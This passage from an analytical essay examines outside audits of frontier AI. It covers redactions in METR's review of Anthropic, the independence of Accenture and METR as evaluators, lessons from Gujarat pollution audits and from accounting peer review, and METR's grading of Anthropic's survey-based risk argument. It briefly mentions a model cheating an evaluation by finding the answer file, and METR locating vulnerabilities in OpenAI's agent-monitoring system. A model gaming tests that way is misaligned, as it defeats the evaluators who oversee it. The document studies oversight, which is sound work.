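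Still, the company under assessment decided what readers could see. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic's stated reason also applies better to some evidence than to others. A description of a training technique would obviously help a competitor. A rounded estimate of how fast algorithms are improving would help much less, although a rival might still learn from it that a line of research was worth pursuing.

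The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted report in November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, calling this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

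Byrne's point is good, because a reason not to publish something is not automatically a reason to withhold it from everyone. MPs may not be able to judge estimates of algorithmic progress themselves, and each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. But a confidential reader with expert help could check whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusion and whether Anthropic removed more than it needed to. The public would still have to rely on someone else's judgment, but no longer on METR's alone.

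Anthropic could also publish the redacted material after a delay. Technical secrets lose value quickly in a fast-moving field, so publishing after six or twelve months might do the company little harm. Delayed publication would suit researchers who want to learn whether METR's methods were sound, but it would be less useful to anyone deciding how to respond to the acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, a year's delay would cover about two years of progress at the earlier pace.

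## Independence, and who pays the auditor

When readers cannot see the evidence behind a report, they have to trust the people who wrote it. How much they should trust those people depends partly on whether they had anything to lose by being harsh.

### The four parts of independence

An auditor is independent if nobody with a stake in the conclusion can influence it. Such influence can come through money, control, personal ties or the power to edit, and any one of these is enough to compromise the auditor's independence.

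| Part | What it requires | An auditor who lacks only this part |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | The auditor's income does not depend on the company or on what the auditor finds | A separate firm that controls its own reports but earns most of its income from this one client |
| Organisational | The company does not own, govern or direct the auditor | A charity-funded laboratory whose board includes the company's research director |
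| Social | The auditor's staff have no close ties to the people they assess and are not hoping to join them | A well-funded non-profit whose lead auditor is married to the company's head of safety |
| Editorial | The auditor decides what the report concludes and can publish it | A university team that needs the company's approval before it publishes |

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, asks for most of this. It says frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators they embed, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to their findings. Evaluators should have full editorial control and funding that would continue after an unfavourable report. The letter has no specific rule about friendships or former colleagues, but it does require evaluators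 to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest.

Independence is different from impartiality, which means judging the evidence without favouring anyone. A campaigner who has decided never to trust an AI company may be independent of it and still treat it unfairly, while a consultant who earns half her income from the company may be fair. Rules tend to concentrate on independence because readers can find out who pays an auditor but can't inspect her state of mind.

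Competence is distinct from both independence and impartiality. A retired judge with no connection to the industry might be independent and impartial, but she would probably not notice that a model had cheated by finding the answer file.

### Why findings might drift towards mildness

The usual argument against letting companies pay their auditors has three premises:

1. Auditors want repeat business.
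2. The company under audit chooses its auditor and pays the bill.
3. Companies prefer mild findings.

Therefore, findings become milder over time.

Clients can shift toward lenient auditors without anyone lying. Suppose half of all companies start with strict auditors and half with lenient ones, and no auditor ever changes a finding. Each year, 30% of the strict auditors' clients and 10% of the lenient auditors' clients switch to the other kind. The strict auditors' share of clients falls to 40% after one year and eventually settles at 25%. X's move from FTI to the more reticent BDO may be an example of such a switch.

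The third premise is the easiest to dispute. A developer may want to hear bad news in private so it can fix the problem, and a developer whose customers distrust lenient auditors may prefer a strict one. The first premise also may not hold for an auditor with many clients, which could lose more from a scandal than from upsetting one of them. The argument must therefore also assume that an auditor cares more about keeping the client than about protecting its reputation.

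### The Gujarat trial

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the best test of the argument, a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, highly polluting plants there had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. The safeguards were strong on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify them for false reports, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

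But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind, cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors presumably did not take all the measurements.

The researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
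- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Engineering colleges that did not compete for this work made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

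Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, with most readings just below it, but the colleges found 59% of the plants over the limit.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system overstated compliance by 29 percentage points. The new system reduced that by 23 points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new one. Incompetence therefore can't explain most of the false reports, since a firm that could measure accurately at one plant could have done so at another.

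About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11. The worst polluters cleaned up most, while the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties, which made an accurate audit a serious threat only to the dirtiest plants. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but it usually issued closure warnings or cut off utilities when a reading was more than ten times the limit.

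The trial strongly supports the argument, but it can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy-based pay began, which suggests that this change helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing separately. They also think the changes depend on one another. Without repeat readings, auditors could have taken the higher fee and reported as before, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still have attracted clients. Two years may also have been too short for the colleges and the auditors to start colluding.

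### What carries over to AI

A regulator could copy most of the Gujarat design for ordinary AI products. Many employers in New York use hiring tools, and a second auditor with the same data could recalculate an impact ratio cheaply. A second laboratory could ask the same version of the health assistant new dosage questions, though it would have to pay two more pharmacists to grade the answers.

The design suits frontier AI less well because there are so few clients and auditors. In the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms served the plants, so a firm that upset one plant could look for work at another. If only four organisations are qualified to assess a frontier developer, and a regulator draws one at random each year, each has a 68% chance of returning to the same developer within four years. An auditor would therefore still have reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

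Frontier AI evaluations are also harder to repeat. The colleges in Gujarat could sample the same chimney with the same equipment. To repeat METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, a second team would need about 11 weeks and Anthropic's consent, and it could reach a different estimate even if neither team made a mistake. Paying auditors for accuracy would then reward them for guessing the second team's estimate. A regulator could still rerun a random fifth of the tests or have someone else regrade a sample of transcripts. These checks would catch invented results, the main problem in Gujarat, much better than they would catch poor judgement.

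Honest reports also reduced pollution because the regulator acted on them. If nobody has the power to act on an audit of a frontier model, paying auditors differently might make their reports more truthful without making any model safer.

### Two arrangements compared

Accenture, a consultancy, and METR both evaluate Anthropic's models, and each lacks part of the independence described above.

| Part | Accenture at Anthropic | METR in 2026 |
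|---|---|---|
| Financial | Weak: Anthropic pays it, and the two companies do other business together | Fairly strong: no payment, but free use of models |
| Organisational | Mixed: a separate company with a joint business group | Strong: a separate non-profit |
| Social | Unclear | Weak: METR reports social ties to company staff |
| Editorial | Unclear, since the details were still unsettled in September 2026 | Fairly strong: METR writes its own conclusions, subject to redactions |

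### Accenture's position

Anthropic (2025) announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group in December 2025, and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on its AI model, Claude. Nine months later, it chose Accenture to evaluate its models from inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build the capacity for it.

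Anthropic will fund the work directly. As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic concedes in the same announcement that the money should come from a pool or from governments, but says that neither source exists yet.

Accenture's other business ties to Anthropic are probably a bigger problem than the fee. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it helps other businesses adopt Claude. If its evaluators found that Claude was unsafe, they would cast doubt on a product their colleagues use and recommend. Accenture could lose money even if Anthropic welcomed the finding, and paying evaluators from a pooled fund would not change that.

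Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and it overlooked signs of fraud. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses the case to argue that financial dependence undermines oversight. US law now restricts the other services that accountants may sell to companies they audit.

The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced the partnership. The letter doesn't mention Accenture, but its rule against other significant business seems to exclude the firm. Several signatories run evaluation organisations that could compete with Accenture for this work, so they stand to gain from the rule. Arthur Andersen illustrates why it is still a good rule.

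Accenture's size partly answers these objections. It has many other customers, and it announced a similar partnership with OpenAI days before the Anthropic deal in December, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). It could survive losing Anthropic far more easily than a small non-profit could survive losing its main client. It also knows how businesses use AI, and might find failures that a research group would miss.

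But the managers at Faculty who run the project have much more to lose than Accenture as a whole, and they will influence what the evaluators write. Investors also seem to value the arrangement. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading after the news. The partnership with OpenAI makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but it also gives Accenture a stake in the reputation of Anthropic's main rival.

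### METR's position

METR took no payment from developers for its 2026 work, but it received free use of their models, and it reports social ties to their staff.

The case against METR's independence begins with its reliance on companies for access, which is much like relying on them for fees. METR cannot study unreleased models or private records unless a company allows it. A grant can replace a lost fee but not lost access to a company's internal models.

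Social ties are harder to assess. An evaluator may find it difficult to write that a friend's team was careless, or may accept an explanation that a stranger would have questioned. Evaluators and developers who belong to the same circle and worry about the same danger, such as loss of control, may also all overlook harms that outsiders would notice. None of the changes made in Gujarat would help with this.

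METR's best defence of its independence is what it has published. In October 2026, METR released the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, in which it had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI announced its agreement with METR less than four weeks later, so METR had evidently not lost access because of the criticism. When METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic was still revising, it also promised to publish an updated review if changes in the final version materially affected its opinions.

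This record deserves some weight, but readers can see only the criticisms that METR published, not any that it softened or dropped. Refusing METR would also have embarrassed OpenAI, which had publicly promised to let evaluators in. A stronger test will be whether a company still admits a critical evaluator when few people would notice a refusal.

Another possible defence is that METR never set out to be an auditor. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR said it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and did not claim to provide meaningful oversight. Its priority was to develop the science of evaluation. That was a fair answer when its work with companies consisted of informal pilots, but it is less convincing now that a parliamentary committee is asking for the evidence behind METR's conclusions.

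### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | What it achieves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | No single company can cut off an auditor's pay | Companies must contribute and give up the choice of auditor |
| Assignment by a regulator | Companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor | The regulator needs legal powers and expert staff, and may bring political pressure |
| Disclosure | Readers learn about conflicts of interest | Staff lose some privacy, and readers have to guess how much the conflicts matter |
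| Cooling-off period | Auditors have less reason to please a future employer | People lose income while they wait, and fewer experts want the job |
| Rotation | Auditors and companies have less time to grow close | Each new auditor must learn how the company works |

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading developers each pay a fixed share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%, into a common fund that would select and pay the assessors. In mid-2025 this would have been about $10–50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, partly to ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling money. If five companies contributed equally and one withdrew in protest, the fund would lose only a fifth of its budget. All five could still withdraw together if they disliked the assessors, unless a law required them to pay.

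Anthropic expects to put an average of at least $200 million a year into evaluation capacity alongside Accenture, four times the top of that range. The main obstacle to a pooled fund is therefore probably getting companies to let someone else decide who receives the money, rather than raising it.

A regulator that assigns auditors can also set a realistic fee, as in Gujarat, where the payment per audit was nearly double what plants had been paying. But two cases suggest that when an evaluator depends on a government, officials can quickly change what it examines or who runs it, though neither case shows a government protecting an AI company. Fortune (2025) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had stopped working on bias, and quoted an objection from the Ada Lovelace Institute, an AI research body, that harms from bias and discrimination are well established. In the United States,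 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of the government's AI evaluation centre and was reportedly forced out within days (Insurance Journal, 2026).

Disclosure is easy enough to require everywhere. It should cover free services, shares and personal ties as well as fees, because evaluators who used to work at a developer may hold shares they cannot yet sell. But disclosure alone can achieve little. Anthropic has been open about paying Accenture, for example, but readers of a favourable report from the firm still won't know how much to discount it.

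Cooling-off periods are expensive where few people have the necessary skills. Paying an evaluator a $300,000 salary to wait a year before joining a developer would cost as much as the cheapest AAL-1 audit in Brundage and colleagues' estimate. A narrower rule could bar evaluators from assessing a former employer for a year or two but let them assess other companies.

Rotation looks like a weak safeguard when companies still choose the next auditor. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years with a plant, but they still reported falsely because a firm that had to leave one plant wanted a good reputation with the others. Rotation also wastes what an auditor has learned. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client takes a lot of work, as it plainly does at a frontier developer.

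For frontier AI, the most promising combination is probably a pooled fund that appoints each evaluator for about three years and excludes any firm that does other significant business with the developer. This would address most of the objections to Accenture. It would do little about METR's social ties, which are hard to avoid while the field remains so small. An easier precaution is to have people without those ties check the evaluator's reasoning before anyone relies on it.

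## Peer review of audits and its record in other fields

In a peer review of an audit, qualified people who did not carry it out examine its methods, evidence and reasoning. American accountants have run organised reviews of one another's work since 1977, and researchers have studied the results for decades. AI auditing has no comparable record. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on outside audits of algorithms, argues that proposals for AI auditing have paid too little attention to research on audits in other fields.

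### Three forms of review

Reviews differ in when they happen and in what the reviewer can do about a problem.

| Form | Timing | What the reviewer can do | Example from US accounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reviewer | Before the auditor issues the report | Have mistakes corrected before anyone relies on the report | A second partner at the firm reviews each audit of a listed company |
| Inspection by an oversight body | After the report, on a selection of finished files | Publish the deficiencies and start disciplinary action | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones every three years |
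| Review of one firm by another | Every few years, on the firm's procedures and a sample of files | Give a public opinion on the firm's quality control | Firms that audited listed companies reviewed one another every three years until the PCAOB replaced this system |

A second partner is the least independent of these reviewers but the only one who can stop a bad report from being published. Inspectors usually review an audit after investors have relied on the report.

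Journal refereeing is a much lighter check, because referees usually read only the manuscript and not the files behind it. An audit of the hiring platform pymetrics passed peer review at an academic conference, and the company marketed it as a peer-reviewed "third-party audit". Many researchers objected in an open letter, because pymetrics had funded the work and several of its employees were co-authors. The referees may have judged the method correctly, but peer review couldn't make the audit independent of the company.

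Repeating an audit's tests is also different from peer review. The engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated auditors' pollution readings but did not assess the auditors' reasoning. A second laboratory could confirm that the health assistant recommended no overdoses in 3,000 answers without noticing that none of the questions were about children. A peer reviewer should notice this, and should also object if the auditor's figures are right but don't fully support the conclusion.

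### How a reviewer finds an omission

Suppose an auditor reports that version 4.1 of the health assistant met the dosage criterion, with no overdoses in 3,000 answers. A reviewer could check this in six steps:

1. **Restate the claims.** The report claims that the auditor tested version 4.1, that the developer had not seen the questions, that two pharmacists graded every answer, and that they found no overdoses.
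2. **List the evidence that each claim needs.** The reviewer should do this before opening the file, because its contents might otherwise shape the reviewer's idea of what it ought to contain.
3. **Compare the list with the file.** The log shows that the auditor sent 3,400 questions, but the file has grades for only 3,000 answers.
4. **Ask for what is missing.** The auditor explains that the pharmacists set aside 400 answers as too vague to grade.
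5. **Repeat a sample.** Another pharmacist regrades 300 of the 3,000 answers. If the first two had missed ten overdoses, this would have about a 65% chance of catching at least one.
6. **Grade the gap.** The reviewer decides whether the missing evidence could change the conclusion.

An auditor who finds one overdose needs about 4,750 answers to show that the true rate is below one in 1,000, so a single overdose among the 400 vague answers would change the result from a pass to a fail. The omission is therefore material, and the reviewer should read all 400.

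### The argument for peer review

The case for peer review depends on five premises:

1. Auditors leave things out.
2. Their omissions leave traces.
3. Reviewers can see those traces.
4. Reviewers will report what they see.
5. Their reports change how auditors behave.

Peer review should make audits more complete if all five are true. If any one is false, a review can still produce a report without improving anything.

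Financial auditing provides plenty of evidence for the first premise. PCAOB inspectors record a "Part I.A" deficiency when they believe a firm gave its opinion without enough appropriate evidence (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?*, 2026). The PCAOB reported such deficiencies in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Auditors of brokerage firms did worse, with inspectors finding faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025 (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

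A deficiency means that the auditor had too little evidence to say the company's accounts were right, though they may have been. The inspectors also choose which audits to examine, so their selection may not be typical. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the audit profession's view, says that the findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm. But even if the true rate were half as high, it would be a poor result for auditors who know that their work may be inspected.

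### Whether reviewers can see what is missing

Auditors can tidy up their files before a reviewer sees them. *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016) compared 47 studies of the two systems. In one of them, a survey by Russell and Armitage, almost half of the audit firms admitted working on the selected files before handing them to the reviewer. A fifth had been able to choose which audits the reviewer saw, and most of those firms picked audits that were unlikely to attract criticism. PCAOB inspections partly share this weakness because firms receive advance notice. An automatic log, with a copy held by an outsider, would be harder to tidy up.

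Reviewers also need enough expertise to recognise a gap. Many researchers believe that the move from peer review to PCAOB inspection made reviewers more independent but less expert. Löhlein cites cases in which inspectors overlooked the riskiest part of an audit or drew the wrong conclusion because they lacked experience in that field. Firms with deficiencies often complained that the inspectors had misunderstood the accounting, though criticised firms might say this whether or not it was true. In one comparison, the PCAOB's reports listed more quality-control weaknesses than unfavourable peer reviews had, but the result changes entirely if the comparison uses favourable peer reviews instead.

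### Deloitte's review of Arthur Andersen

The best-known failure of peer review came just before the end of the system in which accounting firms reviewed each other. In autumn 2001, Deloitte & Touche was finishing a routine review of its competitor Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor and one of the five largest accounting firms. Less than a week before Deloitte was due to present its findings, Enron announced that it would restate four years of audited accounts.

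The Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002) describes how Deloitte extended its review of Andersen. (The Board was a private body, funded by the audit firms' dues, that oversaw peer review.) Deloitte examined a sample of audits from Andersen's Houston office, which had audited Enron and was not in the original selection. It also studied how Andersen handled the kinds of transaction behind Enron's restatement, such as dealings with special purpose entities.

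Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001, then the largest such filing in US history, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002). A month later, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that it had passed a peer review by Deloitte. Deloitte had reviewed 240 of Andersen's audits and found "reasonable assurance" that its quality controls met professional standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review*. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) reported that Deloitte did criticise some of Andersen's documentation, its communication with clients' audit committees, and the letters in which clients' managers vouch for their accounts.

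Critics took this as proof that accountants protect one another. A former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, told the Senate that peer review was "too incestuous". Deloitte may have been lenient, but a simpler explanation for why it missed the failed audits is that it never examined the Enron files. The profession's rules typically excluded audits that were the subject of lawsuits from review, and investors were already suing Andersen over Enron. Because the third premise failed, the case is a poor test of the fourth.

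The exclusion presumably kept reviewers' notes out of court, but it also removed from review the audits most likely to be bad. A separate committee looked into alleged audit failures without interviewing the auditors, and it only occasionally read their working papers. The committee had not yet met with Andersen about Enron when the Board published its last report in 2002.

Deloitte's opinion was also easy to misread. It concerned Andersen's system of quality control, and the Board warned that such opinions give no assurance about any individual audit. An Accountancy Age article repeated Andersen's statement that the review had covered the office responsible for Enron, but neither it nor the Los Angeles Times article mentioned that Deloitte had not examined the Enron audits.

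Overseeing the reviewers did not help either. The Board's staff spent about 700 hours overseeing Deloitte's work and agreed with its favourable opinion. The Board's chairman, Charles Bowsher, had been an Andersen partner until 1981, although there is no sign that this affected the outcome. In January 2002, the Board voted to disband because it believed it could no longer oversee the profession adequately. It recommended a new, independent body whose reviewers could examine anything a firm did.

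### Whether reviewers report what they find

The firm-on-firm system let most firms choose their reviewers. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, collected 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003. In 914 of them, the reviewer was a single firm. The profession's rules prohibited two firms from reviewing each other, and the researchers found no cases of this.

| Opinion | Meaning | Number of reviews |
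|---|---|---|
| Clean | No significant weaknesses | 453 |
| Unmodified, with weaknesses | Significant but not serious weaknesses | 507 |
| Modified | Serious weaknesses | 34 |
| Adverse | Very serious weaknesses | 7 |

A weakness was "significant" if there was more than a remote possibility that the firm had not followed professional standards. Only 4% of firms received a modified or adverse opinion, which looks suspiciously low, but more than half of the opinions listed at least one weakness. Reviewers were therefore willing to criticise other firms in public, though usually gently.

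Reviewers gave more favourable opinions to firms they did not compete with. Löhlein cites a later study by Anantharaman, which found that firms did better in reviews when they chose their own reviewer than when the profession's institute assembled the team. Another study he cites, by Lennox and Pittman, found that firms were more likely to change reviewers after an unfavourable opinion, as a company might replace a strict auditor.

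A competitor might exaggerate faults to win clients, so these results don't prove that competitors were right and friendly reviewers wrong. But Hilary and Lennox read the reviewed firms' response letters and found none that disputed the findings. That suggests the published weaknesses were real, and that the larger problem was weaknesses that friendly reviewers left out.

An official inspector has no clients to win or lose, but can still come under pressure. The share of Big Four audits (those by Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) with a Part I.A deficiency has changed sharply in recent years:

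| Year of inspection | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four audits with a deficiency | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

The figures up to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026) reports the 2025 figure, which the PCAOB published in August 2026. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* reports that EY improved the most, from 18 deficient audits out of 64 to three out of 64. A fall that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

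The firms may have become better at auditing. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post questions this explanation because the earlier trend, if continued, would have produced a rate of 14–17%. Since the start of the second Trump administration, the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Firms see a draft of their inspection report and have 30 days to challenge its findings privately before the board. The board gave all four of the previous year's reports the same date, but this year's dates spanned nine weeks, which might mean that some firms had challenged the findings.

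The post acknowledges that this is speculation. In the same round, inspectors found deficiencies in about a third of the audits they examined at two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, so they were clearly still looking for problems, but they might have been easier on the largest firms. Outsiders can't tell, because the law keeps the drafts and challenges confidential. A regulator could remove much of this doubt by publishing how many findings it dropped after a challenge, even without naming the firms' clients.

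### Whether reports change conduct

Audit firms had a commercial reason to care about the old peer reviews. A firm's number of listed clients rose by an average of 3.5% in the year after a clean opinion and fell by 6.8% after a modified or adverse one. Hilary and Lennox also checked whether the opinions merely confirmed what clients already knew. They found no link between opinions and client gains or losses in the year before publication, and clients responded only to weaknesses they could not have seen for themselves.

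This is good evidence that the opinions contained useful information, but it comes from a minority of firms. Three-quarters of the firms had no net change in clients, and only 41 received a modified or adverse opinion. Because the study measured what clients did, it also can't show directly that auditors did better work afterwards.

The PCAOB's reports seem to have had less influence on clients. Lennox and Pittman found no significant relationship between the weaknesses in those reports and the number of clients a firm gained or lost. One reason may be that the PCAOB gives no overall grade, so a company that could once see the word "adverse" now has to interpret a list of deficiencies. The PCAOB also keeps weaknesses in a firm's quality control secret if the firm fixes them within a year. This encourages firms to fix them but deprives clients of information that would help them compare auditors.

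Research on whether peer review improves audits is mixed. Some of the studies Löhlein reviews found that peer-reviewed firms followed accounting rules more closely or received fewer penalties from regulators, while another found no significant difference in compliance. When review was voluntary, the firms that signed up may already have been more careful. In one survey, only a third of auditors said that peer review had improved their practice, and in another many called it more "cosmetic" than "substantial". Löhlein nevertheless concludes that, on the whole, both peer review and inspection are associated with better audits.

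Reviews are more likely to change conduct if someone has the power to require changes. In the year to June 2001, the profession's peer review committee ordered outside supervision of firms' internal monitoring 38 times. In 19 cases it required a firm to hire an outside consultant, for example to check financial statements before they were issued. It also recommended sanctions against a firm that failed to make changes it had agreed to after an adverse review, and the profession expelled the firm from the section for auditors of listed companies.

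### What AI auditors thought in 2022

Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues published the first broad survey of people who audit AI systems, *Who Audits the Auditors?*, in 2022. They identified 438 people at 189 organisations involved in AI auditing or closely related work, surveyed 152 people and interviewed leading practitioners. Only 56 respondents had personally taken part in an audit, and most respondents were in the United States or Europe.

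The researchers recommended a legal duty to disclose the main parts of audit findings for peer review. In their survey, 82% of respondents favoured compulsory disclosure, but they were split over how much to disclose. The full code, methods and results were the choice of 42%, while 39% wanted only the key measurements. A reviewer who saw only the key measurements could not complete the third step above, because they would have no file to compare with the claims.

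When researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their work, seven provided some documentation and only four linked to results. Several said that confidentiality agreements with clients prevented them from sharing more. The researchers suggest that a database open only to approved readers, like the one airlines have for safety audits, might be a compromise. Laws in New York and the EU have since made some audit results public, so disclosure has probably improved for hiring tools and large platforms.

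Nearly all respondents wanted compulsory audits, but 53% would limit the requirement to high-stakes systems and 42% would apply it to every AI system. Respondents were almost equally divided over whether the law should define what an audit must contain. Accrediting auditors was among the least popular ideas, and 75 respondents ranked it last.

The fifth premise looked especially weak for AI. Four-fifths of the auditors had recommended changes that nobody made, and 65% said the organisations they audited would not commit to fixing problems by a set date. If companies ignore an audit, a review that finds a mistake in it may make little difference to them.

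One journalist who audits algorithms works at an organisation that shares all its data, methods and code with the company under investigation before publication, because the company has a strong incentive to find errors. This review is a good way to catch false accusations but is much less useful for finding omissions, since the company has no reason to point out a harm the auditor missed.

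## Outside reviews of AI risk reports and evaluations

Most published reviews in AI examine what a developer has written about its own models. METR published six reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. Five cover risk reports by Anthropic, in which the company assesses how dangerous its models are and gives its reasons, and one covers OpenAI's testing methods. None of these six examines another third party's audit. Gerchick and colleagues examined other people's audits in New York, but they worked from the published versions.

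The six reviews therefore provide little evidence about peer review of audits. They resemble an accountant's attestation engagement, in which an outsider checks a company's own statement. They can show whether an outsider with access finds faults in a developer's argument and whether the developer responds, but not whether AI auditors would be frank about one another's work or whether METR's own judgement is sound.

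### The survey behind Anthropic's February 2026 report

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for other fields because its staff understand it best. Anthropic supported its conclusion by arguing that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company.

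Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Five of the 16 participants first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted the five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

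The miscount is the most obvious error, but the choice of answer options matters more. Suppose all 16 employees thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior colleague. That is far from "very low", but they would all have ticked the lowest box, and Anthropic could truthfully have reported a unanimous result.

Following up on only the worrying answers also leaves mistakes in the other answers uncorrected. If three of the other 11 employees had also misread the question and would have given a higher answer on a second look, nobody would have found out. METR rated this a minor issue. It saw no reason, from the summaries it received, to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees.

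The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Its title included "ASL 4", Anthropic's name for the safety level the company was trying to rule in or out, and the key question appeared under a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR doubted that employees could judge the matter well even with a neutral question. Its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of what people say about AI's effect on their own work.

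### How METR graded the argument

METR selected five claims that the argument depended on and assessed each on three criteria. Adequacy of information is whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly, without ambiguities it could easily have resolved. Analytical rigour is whether the reasoning supports the claim and the stated confidence is appropriate. Agreement is whether METR believes the claim, based on evidence in the report or from elsewhere.

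METR used three grades for information and rigour. "Sufficient" means METR found no issues, or only minor ones unlikely to affect the report's key conclusion. "Significant issues" create meaningful uncertainty about a claim but do not affect the key conclusion. "Critical issues" are severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with that conclusion. METR found no critical issues.

| Anthropic's claim | Rigour | Information | METR's view |
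|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate research in key fields and is not very close to doing so | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| The risk would still be very low if every AI developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |
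| If Anthropic becomes less confident about what Opus 4.6 cannot do, its risk reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |

These grades come from an updated version of the review. In the original, METR also found a significant issue with the information, which was the miscounted answer.

METR was uncertain about the second claim because a model could be dangerous without automating research completely. AI could make progress much faster by doing all the engineering, running the experiments and analysing the results, even if humans still chose the direction of research. Anthropic also gave no explicit argument that automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did in fields such as biology or cybersecurity. METR thought this was probably true but lacked the expertise to investigate it deeply.

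The grades look milder than METR's opinion of the argument. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied solely on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. Since a fault is critical only if it makes METR disagree, this outside evidence also made the grades milder. A reader who sees "significant issues" might suppose that Anthropic had nearly proved its case, whereas METR called the evidence "inadequate". A separate grade for whether the report's own evidence establishes its conclusion would have made METR's opinion clearer.

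Part of the evidence that persuaded METR also came too late to inform the release, because it came from months of harmless public use. Such evidence is never available for a model that a company uses only internally.

### Two months of exchanges and two versions

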